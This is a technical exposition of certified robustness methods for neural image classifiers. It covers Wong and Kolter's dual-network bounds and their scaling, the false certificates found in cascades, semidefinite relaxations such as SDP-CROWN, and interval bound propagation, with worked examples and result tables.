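The two-neuron network shows where the improvement comes from. Both neurons output 0 at the original point, so a small change in the weights that connect them to the output doesn't affect the ordinary loss. But the margin can fall quickly as the input moves away from that point, which lowers J. If we multiply both weights by a, the margin at the original point stays at 3.5 while J becomes 3.5 − 3a. Training on J therefore makes the weights smaller.

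Training can also change the biases. If both hidden neurons have a bias of −1 instead of 0, the true smallest margin rises from 1.5 to 2.5, and J rises from 0.5 to 2. The network becomes more robust, and the gap between the bound and the true margin halves. With biases of −2, both neurons are off throughout the ball and the gap is zero.

In that last case the two neurons do nothing for inputs in the ball, and something similar happens in real networks. Wong and colleagues note that for a network with one hidden layer, the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ is ε times the sum of the absolute values in a product of the weight matrices. It therefore penalises large weights, and the penalty grows with the radius. They found that the networks were typically over-regularised, with many filters and weights falling to exactly zero, so even large networks left much of their capacity unused.

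Training usually starts with a small radius and increases it. Wong and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, in one of their MNIST experiments. A likely reason is that an untrained network has very wide bounds at the full radius, and shrinking all the weights may be the quickest way to reduce the loss.

Robust training made real networks easier to certify. Wong and Kolter found that their robustly trained networks had few unstable neurons and tight pre-activation bounds, which agrees with Tjeng and colleagues' counts.

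Salman and colleagues measured how much the dual shortcut loosens the certificate by solving every linear program exactly, both for the pre-activation bounds and for the margins. They used MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. For a PGD-trained network at radius 0.1, exact solutions lowered the certified error from 71.34% to 61.59%. For a network trained by Wong and Kolter's method at the same radius, they lowered it only from 18.32% to 17.24%. A complete verifier found a true error of 14.45%, so most of the gap between certified and true error came from the triangle relaxation. For a network trained by the same method at radius 0.3, exact solutions lowered the certified error from 66.85% to 60.17%. The true error was 59.85%, so nearly all of the gap came from the shortcut. However, that network was of little practical use because it misclassified 39.22% of the unaltered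 digits.

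## How far did the Carnegie Mellon method scale in 2018?

Wong and Kolter first tried the method on four datasets with small networks. For the three image datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers), they used one design, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters, a layer of 100 neurons, and the ten logits. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies unchanged at every position in the image. For the fourth dataset, on human activity, they used a single hidden layer of 500 neurons.

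| Dataset | Radius ε | Training | Clean error | PGD attack error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
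| SVHN | 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

For the robustly trained networks, the attack error and the certified error are close, so we know the true worst-case error to within 7 percentage points on SVHN and within 3 on the other datasets. The main drawback of robust training is a higher clean error, which more than doubled on Fashion-MNIST.

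The text of the paper gives slightly higher figures for SVHN than its table does, at 34.52% under PGD and 42.09% certified. An appendix also gives the certified error for human activity as 22.80% instead of 21.90%. Wong and Kolter don't explain these differences, which may come from separate training runs. If so, a gap of about one percentage point between two networks means little.

An ordinary network with a certified error of 100% at radius 0.1 can still have certificates at smaller radii. Wong and Kolter also searched for the largest radius at which they could certify each MNIST test image, which took five or six steps of Newton's method per image. The images that the ordinary network classified correctly had certificates up to a radius of about 0.007, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Robust training raised this to about 0.1, the radius used in training.

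With some random initial weights, the MNIST network never converged when trained at the full radius from the start. All of those runs succeeded when Wong and Kolter started at radius 0.05 and raised it steadily to 0.1 over the first 50 epochs.

The networks also seemed too small for the harder datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, Wong and Kolter saw no overfitting and suspected that the network's capacity limited its performance. They concluded that SVHN needed a larger network too. But even the small MNIST network took about five hours to train for 100 epochs on one graphics card, between 100 and 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training. Computing the bound requires a separate vector for every colour value in an image. Images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, have about 150,000 colour values each at the usual resolution, and Wong and Kolter called the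 method "completely infeasible" at that scale.

### Dual layers for other architectures

Wong and colleagues made three changes in their follow-up paper. The first extended the method beyond plain chains of linear layers and ReLUs. The original derivation did not cover skip connections, which carry a layer's values past the next few layers and add them back later. Many modern image classifiers are residual networks, or ResNets, which use these connections.

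Wong and colleagues break the dual network into separate pieces, one for each operation in the original network. Let z be the values entering an operation f. Its dual layer receives a signal ν′ from the output side and produces a signal ν to send further back, along with a number h that satisfies

ν′ · f(z) − ν · z ≤ h  for every z within the known bounds

If we add these inequalities over a chain of operations, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Only the margin and the input remain. With ν₁ as the signal that reaches the input, the result is

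smallest margin ≥ −ν₁ · x − ε‖ν₁‖₁ − (the sum of all the h's)

The smallest valid h comes from a Fenchel conjugate. The conjugate of a function g is

g*(y) = max over x of { x · y − g(x) }

The conjugate of a function g at y is the maximum of x · y − g(x) over all x. We encode an operation as a function that is 0 when the output is what the operation produces from the input, and infinite otherwise. The conjugate of that function is then the maximum of the left-hand side of the first inequality. Any upper bound on this maximum also works as h, but a looser bound weakens the certificate.

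For a linear layer Wz + b, the dual layer sends back ν = Wᵀν′. The left-hand side is then ν′ · b for every z, so this step adds no looseness. For an unstable ReLU with bounds −2 and 2 and an incoming signal of 1, the dual layer sends back 1/2. The left-hand side is max(0, z) − z/2, which is at most 1 in this range, so h is 1. Each triangle in the two-neuron example added the same amount to the bound. The new construction therefore gives the same bound as the old one on a plain ReLU network.

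A skip connection sends a value to two places, so two signals come back to that point in the dual network, and the program adds them, as backpropagation does. Software can therefore build the dual of a whole network automatically from a library of dual layers, much as existing tools compute gradients. Wong and colleagues call this procedure AutoDual.

The library also supports activations other than ReLUs. Wong and colleagues derive a dual layer for the hard tanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1, and refer to earlier work for smooth activations such as the sigmoid. However, a reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, pointed out that all the experiments used ReLU networks.

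Batch normalization, a common training aid, fits the method less well. It rescales a layer's values by their mean and spread over a batch of images, so the result for one image depends on the others in the batch, which the theory does not cover. Wong and colleagues get around this by treating the scale and shift as fixed numbers. But normalization also moves pre-activations towards zero, where more neurons are unstable and the triangles are taller. The researchers found that normalization could help training converge but made the bound worse.

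### Estimating the bound with random numbers

The second change stopped the computation needed for sums such as ‖ν₁‖₁, which adds up the absolute value of each pixel's effect on a neuron, from growing quadratically.

To estimate this sum, Wong and colleagues multiply each pixel's effect by a random number from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, and add the products. Suppose a neuron depends on two pixels, with effects of 3 and −4. The total, 3R₁ − 4R₂, has the same distribution as a single Cauchy number multiplied by |3| + |−4| = 7. Half of all standard Cauchy numbers lie between −1 and 1, so half of these totals lie between −7 and 7. We can therefore estimate the 7 by computing many totals with fresh random numbers and taking the median of their absolute values. An average wouldn't work, because the tails are so heavy that it doesn't converge as more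 totals are added.

Since the dual network is linear, a program can pass the random vectors through it without computing the individual effects. Most of the experiments used 50 random vectors, whereas the exact calculation for CIFAR-10 needs 3,072 for the colour values alone. The number of vectors stays the same as the network grows, so the amount of computation rises only in proportion to the network's size. Training also takes less memory, because the gradient passes only through the entries that were medians.

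The same method estimates the triangle terms, the sum of l[ν]₊ over the unstable neurons. The positive part of a number is half the sum of the number and its absolute value, so each sum splits into a plain total, which needs only one vector, and a sum of absolute values, which the Cauchy method can estimate. The derivation in the appendix weights the random numbers by l at unstable neurons and by 0 elsewhere. The theorem in the main text gives different weights, u/(u − l) at stable neurons and 0 at unstable ones, which do not match the bound.

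Wong and colleagues compared the exact method with random projections on a single convolutional layer with MNIST-sized inputs. The exact method ran out of memory at around 50,000 hidden units, while random projections handled 4.2 million in under a second. The gain on the original MNIST network was smaller. Training had taken five hours for 100 epochs, or three minutes per epoch. With 10 random vectors, an epoch took less than a minute, although on a different graphics card.

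Wong and colleagues could also train this small network with the exact bound, which gave a certified error of 4.48%, compared with 4.99% for training with 50 random vectors. The estimates therefore raised the error by about half a percentage point. Both figures are lower than the 5.82% that Wong and Kolter had reported for the same design. The exact version used the same network and bound as that earlier work, so its improvement must come from the training procedure. Wong and colleagues started training at a radius of 0.01 instead of 0.05 and halved the learning rate every ten epochs after the first 20.

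### Is an estimated bound still a proof?

A median of random totals may fall below the true sum. The estimated bound on the margin would then be too high, and it could appear to certify an image that is not robust. A NIPS reviewer objected to the word "provable" for this reason and suggested a title with "statistical guarantees" instead.

The objection doesn't apply if the estimates only guide training. An error in the training loss may produce a worse network, but it can't produce a false certificate, because the verifier computes a new bound for the finished network. The verifier doesn't have to store anything for gradients, so it can compute the dual bound J exactly, without random numbers. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer accepted that the test-time bound doesn't have to be probabilistic but still asked them to make clear that the training guarantee is statistical.

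For cases where even one exact evaluation takes too much computation, Wong and colleagues offer a bound that holds with high probability. They replace the median with a geometric mean, whose chance of being far too low has a known limit, and enlarge the result to allow for error. All the estimates in the network must hold at once, and the small MNIST network requires 6,572 of them. To reach 99% confidence, they take the largest of ten estimates, each from 200 random vectors, and increase it by about 28%. This takes 2,000 random vectors for the pixel terms alone, while the exact bound needs only about 900 vectors for a typical image. The high-probability version could therefore save work only on much larger inputs or networks.

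### Results on CIFAR-10

With these changes, Wong and colleagues trained networks more than ten times larger than any in earlier work on certified robustness. The "small" network is Wong and Kolter's design. The "large" network has four convolutional layers and two layers of 512 neurons, and the ResNet has four residual blocks.

| Dataset | Network | Hidden units | Seconds per epoch | Radius ε | Clean error | Certified error |
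|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small | 4,804 | 74 | 0.1 | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| MNIST | Large | 28,064 | 667 | 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST | Small | 4,804 | 74 | 0.3 | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| MNIST | Large | 28,064 | 667 | 0.3 | 12.61% | 45.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 6,244 | 48 | 2/255 | 38.91% | 52.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 62,464 | 466 | 2/255 | 31.28% | 46.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 107,496 | 1,685 | 2/255 | 31.72% | 46.11% |
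| CIFAR-10 | Small | 6,244 | 48 | 8/255 | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 62,464 | 466 | 8/255 | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 107,496 | 1,685 | 8/255 | 71.33% | 78.22% |

The training times are consistent with a cost that grows roughly linearly with the number of hidden units. On CIFAR-10, the large network has ten times as many hidden units as the small one and takes just under ten times as long per epoch. The ResNet takes longer than expected from its size alone, and its 60 epochs take about 28 hours.

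The ResNet's certified error of 46.11% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 was a large improvement on the previous best of 80%. But nearly half of the test images still had no certificate of correct classification, under perturbations of less than 1% of the colour range. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that it is ironic for a paper about scaling to stop at CIFAR-10.

At 8/255, the ResNet's certified error is 78.22%, and its error on unaltered images is 71.33%. A better verifier could therefore lower this network's certified error by at most seven points. Training at the larger radius produced a network that classified only about 29% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Adversarial training gave much better results against known attacks. Wong and colleagues reported that Mądry and colleagues' network had an error of 53% under attack at the same radius, though without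 a proof that stronger attacks would fail.

Wong and colleagues also trained networks for Euclidean balls, using normally distributed random numbers in place of Cauchy ones. They chose the radii to give each ball about the same volume as the corresponding ℓ∞ ball. On CIFAR-10 the ResNet's certified error was 48.04%, similar to its error for the ℓ∞ ball. On MNIST every network's certified error was above 55%, far higher than for the ℓ∞ ball. Balls of equal volume can differ in difficulty, since the Euclidean radius of 1.58 allows an attacker to turn two pixels from black to white, which the ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 prevents.

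### Why didn't larger networks help more?

A larger network can represent more functions, but it did not always have a lower certified error. The large network did better than the small one at the smaller radii, but its certified error was four percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and two and a half points higher on MNIST at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the ResNet had 72% more hidden units than the large network, and its certified error was only half a point lower.

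Wong and colleagues attribute the unused capacity to the bound, which penalises large weights in proportion to the radius. The penalty tends to set weights to exactly zero because it uses their absolute values, so it pushes small weights towards zero as strongly as large ones. A weight stays nonzero only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty is four times as strong at a radius of 8/255 as at 2/255.

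Wong and Kolter had already seen the effect in their small MNIST network. Most weights in its convolutional filters were close to zero, and some filters were entirely zero. In the last hidden layer, about 90% of the neurons were off everywhere in the ball around a typical image. Such neurons keep the bound tight but contribute nothing to the classification of that image. If a neuron is off throughout the ball around every training image, the loss no longer depends on its weights, so they receive no gradient that could turn it back on.

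This account fits the large CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 well. Its clean error rose to 80.56% along with its certified error, as we would expect if the penalty had removed most of what the network could learn. The account fits MNIST at 0.3 less well, because the large network had a lower clean error than the small one but a higher certified error.

An excessive penalty also doesn't fully explain how a larger network can do worse than a smaller one. A wider network can match a narrower one if its extra filters are set to zero, so when it does worse, either training has failed to find that solution or the network has overfitted. Wong and colleagues report overfitting in one experiment on MNIST at radius 0.1. As they widened the network in steps, the certified error fell from 6.51% to 4.79%, then rose to 5.27% at the greatest width. Overfitting means fitting the training data too closely, while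 an excessive penalty prevents the network from fitting it closely enough, so the two explanations must apply to different cases.

The large network also has more layers than the small one. Each extra ReLU layer, unlike extra width, can loosen the bound, because Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes allow negative outputs that a ReLU can't produce. This probably isn't decisive at small radii, since adding layers in another MNIST experiment at radius 0.1 lowered the certified error from 5.28% to 4.20%.

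The tables give one figure for each network, with no measure of variation between runs, and the training details clearly affect the results. At radius 0.3, one of the small convolutional MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues analysed had a certified error of 35.03%, eight points lower than the small network here. The small and large networks here differ by only two and a half points. Networks trained with the much looser interval bounds also beat these results later, so the 2018 figures are not the limit of what networks of this size can achieve.

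### Cascades and their false certificates

The third change was to use several networks to make up for the lost capacity. Wong and colleagues trained one network on all the data and removed the training examples it could certify. They then trained a second network on the remaining examples, and so on. To classify a new image, this cascade tries the networks in order and returns the answer of the first one that can certify its prediction.

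The paper reported large improvements from cascades. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet cascade lowered the certified error from 46.11% to 36.41% at 2/255 and from 78.22% to 70.95% at 8/255. On MNIST at 0.1, a cascade of small networks lowered it from 4.99% to 3.13%. The abstract gives 3.1% and 36.4% as the main results.

Cascades usually raised the clean error. It rose from 31.72% to 35.93% for the ResNet at 2/255, and from 12.61% to 35.24% for the large MNIST network at 0.3. Wong and colleagues explain that a cascade in effect pushes the clean and certified errors towards each other. The clean error fell slightly at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the two were already close.

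The certified errors of the cascades turned out to be invalid. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade can issue a false certificate even when every certificate from its individual networks is true, because a small change to the image can change which network answers.

Suppose the input is a single number t and the radius is 1. The first network classifies t as "cat" when it is positive and "dog" otherwise, and the second always returns "dog". At t = 0.5, the first network has no certificate because its answer changes at 0, which is within the radius. The second network certifies "dog", so the cascade returns "dog" with a certificate. Now the attacker moves the input to t = 1.2, only 0.7 away. The first network returns "cat" everywhere from 0.2 to 2.2, so it certifies "cat", and the cascade returns "cat". The cascade's certificate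 at 0.5 was therefore false, even though both networks' certificates were correct.

The example also gets past the detection system that flags every image without a certificate. If "dog" was the right answer, the altered image is an adversarial example, but the cascade certifies it, so the system doesn't flag it.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this and tested it on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained. The attack picks a network in the cascade whose prediction differs from the current answer, then uses PGD to look for a nearby image that this network can certify and no earlier network can. If running the certifier at every step takes too much computation, the attack can use the gap between the logits to estimate how likely a certificate is. It also tries the last network, whose prediction the cascade returns without a certificate if all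 the others have failed.

In the worst cases, the attack succeeded on 88% of the images that a cascade had classified correctly and supposedly certified, and it reduced one cascade's accuracy to 11%, compared with a claimed certified accuracy of 97%. A cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best single network, so adding networks had usually made the classifier less robust. Mangal and colleagues conclude that published certified accuracies for cascades are invalid. Without cascades, the 2018 paper's best certified errors are 3.67% on MNIST at 0.1, and 46.11% and 78.22% on CIFAR-10.

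Mangal and colleagues combine several networks by weighted voting, and the ensemble's certificates are valid whenever its members' certificates are. They show by a thought experiment that the ensemble can certify more inputs than any member alone. The members must differ enough to correct one another's failures but agree often enough to win the vote. They left training such a set of networks to future work.

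## Did semidefinite relaxations give better certificates?

A semidefinite program is a linear program whose variables form a matrix, with the extra requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. A symmetric matrix P is positive semidefinite if aᵀPa is at least 0 for every vector a. Equivalently, we can assign a vector to each row so that the entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the vectors for rows i and j. Such matrices form a convex set, so a solver can find the optimum, though far more slowly than for a linear program.

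Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang at Stanford published two certificates based on semidefinite relaxations in 2018. One bounds the gradient of a network with a single hidden layer, and they used it to train networks. The other relaxes the ReLUs, and they used it only to verify networks after training.

### A bound on the gradient

Within the ball, the margin can't fall by more than ε times the size of the largest gradient there, where size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) bounds that size for networks with one hidden layer. The gradient in these networks is Wᵀdiag(v)s, where W is the first layer's weight matrix and diag(v) is the matrix with v, the difference between two classes' output weights, on its diagonal. The vector s has a 1 for each neuron that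 is on and a 0 for each that is off.

The method doesn't ask which combinations of on and off can occur near the image. It lets every entry of s take any value from 0 to 1, which gives the problem

maximise tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s  with each sⱼ between 0 and 1 and each tⱼ between −1 and 1

Here t supplies the signs that turn the sum of entries into a sum of absolute values. The objective contains products of unknowns, and the problem resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about splitting a graph in two, which has a well-known semidefinite relaxation. To relax their problem in the same way, Raghunathan and colleagues rescale s to run from −1 to 1, put 1, t and s into one list y, and allow any positive semidefinite matrix P with diagonal entries of at most 1 in place of the matrix of products yyᵀ.

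The dual of this program is an eigenvalue problem. Write M for the matrix of weights in the objective, ⟨M, P⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries, and D for the number of rows. For any list c of D numbers,

⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cⱼ, 0)

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all are negative. To see why, split M into M − diag(c) and diag(c). The first part contributes at most λ⁺ times the sum of P's diagonal, which is at most D, and the second at most the sum of the positive cⱼ. Training adjusts c along with the weights, and since every c gives a valid bound, a certificate comes out of training without a solver.

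The program depends on the weights but not on the image, so solving it once for each of the 45 pairs of digits is enough for the whole test set. Training by other methods doesn't produce a c, and for networks trained that way, solving all 45 programs took about eight hours per network.

On MNIST at radius 0.1, a network of 500 hidden neurons trained this way had a clean error of 4.2% and a certified error of 35%. Wong and Kolter's convolutional network had a certified error of 5.82%, but it was deeper, so the two figures are weak evidence of which relaxation is better. For a fairer test, Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same small design on their own bound, which certified it to an error of 26%. The gradient bound gave 93% on that network, and the linear program gave 99% on the network trained with the gradient bound. Raghunathan and colleagues concluded that the two approaches were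 comparable but complementary, since each certified only the network trained for it.

### Writing the ReLU as a product

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start again from the ReLU. The equation z = max(0, ẑ) is equivalent to three conditions:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z(z − ẑ) = 0

The third constraint makes z equal to either 0 or ẑ, and the other two ensure that it is the larger. An input x between l and u satisfies (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which expands to x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Nothing has been relaxed yet, so the problem is as hard as before.

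Let v be the vector containing 1, all the inputs and all the neuron outputs, and let P = vvᵀ. Let P[x] denote the entry that holds x, and P[xz] the entry that holds the product of x and z. Each pre-activation is a linear combination of entries in v, so every condition above becomes linear in P. For example, the third becomes P[z²] = P[ẑz]. But P must also have rank one, and the set of rank-one matrices is not convex. The relaxation drops the rank condition and requires only that P be positive semidefinite. Deeper networks need the same constraints for every layer, with bounds on each layer's outputs in place of l and u.

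A geometric picture shows how much freedom this leaves a single neuron. Each variable is now a vector. The vector e for the constant 1 has length 1, P[ẑ] is the extent of ẑ along e, and P[ẑ²] is the squared length of ẑ. The product condition says that z is perpendicular to z − ẑ, so z lies on the sphere that has ẑ as a diameter. Its greatest possible extent along e is therefore

P[z] ≤ (P[ẑ] + √P[ẑ²]) / 2

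If P has rank one, √P[ẑ²] is the absolute value of ẑ, and the right-hand side equals max(0, ẑ). The relaxation becomes loose when P[ẑ²] is larger than the square of P[ẑ].

### What the matrix keeps and the triangles lose

Raghunathan and colleagues compare the relaxations on the two-neuron network used earlier, with z1 = max(0, x1 + x2), z2 = max(0, x1 − x2), and each input between −1 and 1. The true maximum of z1 + z2 is 2, but the triangle relaxation gives 3 because it allows both neurons to output 1.5 when their pre-activations are 1.

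By the formula above, an output of 1.5 needs P[ẑ²] = 4. For the two neurons,

P[ẑ1²] = P[x1²] + P[x2²] + 2P[x1x2]

P[ẑ2²] = P[x1²] + P[x2²] − 2P[x1x2]

Since P[x1²] and P[x2²] are at most 1, the first neuron requires P[x1x2] = 1 and the second requires P[x1x2] = −1. The matrix has only one entry for x1x2, so it can't meet both requirements. The linear program has no such entry, so it doesn't enforce this consistency. The attacker's best choice is to set the entry to 0. Both squares are then 2, each output is at most (1 + √2)/2, and the sum is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

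For the margin 3.5 − z1 − z2, the semidefinite bound is 1.09, compared with 0.5 from the linear program and a true value of 1.5. If the constant is 2.5 instead, the semidefinite bound is 0.09, which certifies the point that the linear program could not certify.

The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the linear program can grow with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues consider one layer of m neurons with d inputs, where each weight is chosen at random to be −1 or 1 and an attacker tries to maximize the sum of the outputs. In the linear program, every neuron can output d/2 at once at the centre of the ball, for a total of md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite optimum is at most a constant times (m√d + d√m). When m = d, the linear program's bound is therefore larger by a factor that grows like √d.

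Salman and colleagues leave this relaxation out of their framework for methods that relax each layer separately. They also say they do not see how to extend the relaxation to operations such as max-pooling, which takes the largest of several values.

### When the linear program is tighter

For a single ReLU taken alone, no convex relaxation is tighter than the triangle. Suppose a network has one neuron, whose pre-activation ranges from −7 to 1. Its output is at most 1, and the linear program gives exactly this bound. The semidefinite program allows P[ẑ] = −1/3 and P[ẑ²] = 9, which satisfy the input constraint, and the output can then reach (−1/3 + 3)/2 = 4/3. If the margin is 1.2 − z, the linear program therefore certifies the point but the semidefinite program does not.

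The same holds for a chain with one neuron per layer. Each layer's output depends on a single number with a known range, so the linear program is exact at every step, and the matrix has no dependence between neighbouring neurons to capture. A verifier can combine the two relaxations by adding the triangle inequalities to the semidefinite program, because they are linear in the entries of P. The resulting bound is at least as tight as the bound from either relaxation alone, but the larger program is no easier to solve.

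### Certifying networks trained for something else

The semidefinite program did better in real networks, which have many neurons per layer. Raghunathan and colleagues tested it at radius 0.1 on 1,000 MNIST images and three fully connected networks. Two have a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, and the third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons.

| How the network was trained | PGD attack error | Certified error: gradient bound | Certified error: linear program | Certified error: semidefinite program |
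|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the gradient bound | 15% | 35% | 97% | 20% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 18% | 93% | 22% | 20% |
| Against PGD | 9% | not applicable | 100% | 18% |

In the first row, the gradient-trained network's true worst-case error is between 15% and 20%, so 15 to 20 percentage points of the 35% that the earlier paper reported came from the looseness of the gradient bound. The linear program fails on this network because 75% of its hidden neurons switch between on and off for a typical image, compared with only 20% in the network trained on Wong and Kolter's bound. Even on that network, the semidefinite program certified slightly more images than the bound used in training.

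The result for the PGD-trained network matters most, because its training did nothing to make it easy to certify. The 9% of images that withstood the attack but could not be certified may include some that a stronger attack would break. After the attack, the true class's score was still higher than the next highest by 1.2 on average among images without a certificate, compared with 4.5 among those with one. Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier, developed at the same time, also certified a PGD-trained MNIST network at this radius, a convolutional one with a certified error of 7.2%.

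The semidefinite program depends heavily on its bounds for the hidden layers. Its certified error was above 90% without the constraints that relate the square of each hidden output to that output's range. The experiments used interval arithmetic to compute these ranges for both the semidefinite and linear programs, so the 100% in the last row makes the triangle relaxation look weaker than it is with good bounds.

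The drawback was that the semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. At that rate, 1,000 images would take over two weeks on one such machine, and the bound was far too slow to use in training.

### Making the program scale

Standard solvers for semidefinite programs use interior-point methods, whose memory use grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that a network of 10,000 neurons would need about 10 petabytes.

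Their solver returns to the eigenvalue form of the dual. It improves the dual variables by gradient steps, each of which needs only the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of a large matrix. The Lanczos method approximates this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, and each product takes about as much computation as a forward and backward pass through the network. The solver never stores the matrix, so memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Because an approximate eigenvalue isn't enough for a proof, the solver computes it exactly for the final certificate. On a large convolutional network, the exact computation takes five minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for the approximation.

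Dathathri and colleagues applied it to convolutional networks trained without any regard to verification, using 500 test images for each.

| Dataset and radius | Neurons | Clean error | PGD attack error | Certified error: linear program | Certified error: semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 99.6% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | about 10,000 | 25.8% | 47.0% | 94.2% | 60.4% |
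| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | about 20,000 | 19.7% | 36.0% | 97.8% | 67.2% |

They also retested the fully connected PGD-trained network from 2018. Tighter hidden-layer bounds from CROWN lowered its certified error from 18% to 9.0%, close to an attack error of 6.6%.

For an already trained network, these certificates are far better than those from the linear program, but they did not produce the best certified classifier. The lowest certified error that Dathathri and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 52.2%, for a network with a clean error of 32.2%. Two years earlier, Wong and colleagues' ResNet had reached 46.11% with a similar clean error, by training on a much weaker bound. The solver also took up to three hours per image on a graphics card, and the gap between attack and certificate widened as networks grew. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial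 Examples* (2020) proves that, for a simplified version of the attack and under mild assumptions, the certificate is exact with one hidden layer. It also explains why the certificate is usually conservative with several. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, derive further conditions for exactness, again for a single layer.

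More recent work keeps the idea but gives up the large matrix. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, consider Euclidean (ℓ2) balls, where the linear methods are especially weak. α-CROWN builds its lines for a box around the ball, and in n dimensions the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN uses a small semidefinite program to derive lines that hold on the ball itself, at the price of one extra parameter per layer. For two neurons with inputs in a disc of radius 1 around zero, the box gives

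max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1

while the new bound replaces the 1 with 1/√2, about 0.71.

The largest network in their tests had about 65,000 neurons and classified CIFAR-10 images. At a Euclidean radius of 8/255, which is a much smaller ball than the ℓ∞ ball with that radius, SDP-CROWN gave a certified error of 36.5% in 73 seconds per image. α-CROWN gave 97.5%, and PGD fooled the network on 27.5% of the images. The full semidefinite program was practical only for their smallest MNIST network, where it took 0.3 hours per image and was much tighter, with a certified error of 47% against 67.5% for SDP-CROWN. (Chiu and colleagues also mention earlier work by Batten and others that tightened the full program with extra linear constraints, known as cuts.)

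However, Chiu and colleagues had retrained all these networks so that their outputs could change only slowly with the input. Without such training, SDP-CROWN's bounds become looser. The method encloses the possible values at each layer in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. Multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts the ellipsoid, and an aligned ellipsoid that encloses the tilted one can be far too wide in some directions. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the tilted ellipsoid and replace the computationally demanding matrix condition with a simpler one that implies it. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without the restriction, they report gains in verified accuracy of 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods, again for Euclidean balls.

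## Why could looser interval bounds train better networks?

Interval arithmetic is much faster than the semidefinite program and usually much looser. Yet in 2018 Gowal and colleagues trained networks on interval bounds and got lower certified errors than linear-programming training did on most of the standard benchmarks. The gains were largest at the larger radii, where we would expect a loose bound to do the most harm.

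### Passing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time. A layer's bounds together describe a box, with a centre μ and a radius r that each have one entry per neuron. At the input, the centre is the image and every entry of the radius is ε. An affine layer with weights W and biases b turns this box into a new one:

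μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The centre passes through the layer like any other input. The contributions to the radius never cancel, because the method takes each input at whichever end of its range is worst for that neuron. The new bounds are l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so the bounds after it are max(0, l) and max(0, u).

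In the two-neuron example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1, so each pre-activation has centre 0 and radius 2, which is exact, and each output lies between 0 and 2. The box of outputs includes the corner where both equal 2, although the first neuron reaches 2 only at x = (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). IBP's lower bound on the margin 3.5 − z1 − z2 is therefore 3.5 − 4 = −0.5. The linear program gave a bound of 0.5, and the true smallest margin is 1.5.

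The IBP bound would be loose even without the ReLUs. The sum would then be 2·x1, which is at most 2, and a linear program would find that maximum exactly. IBP would still give 4, because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same x1 and that their x2 terms cancel.

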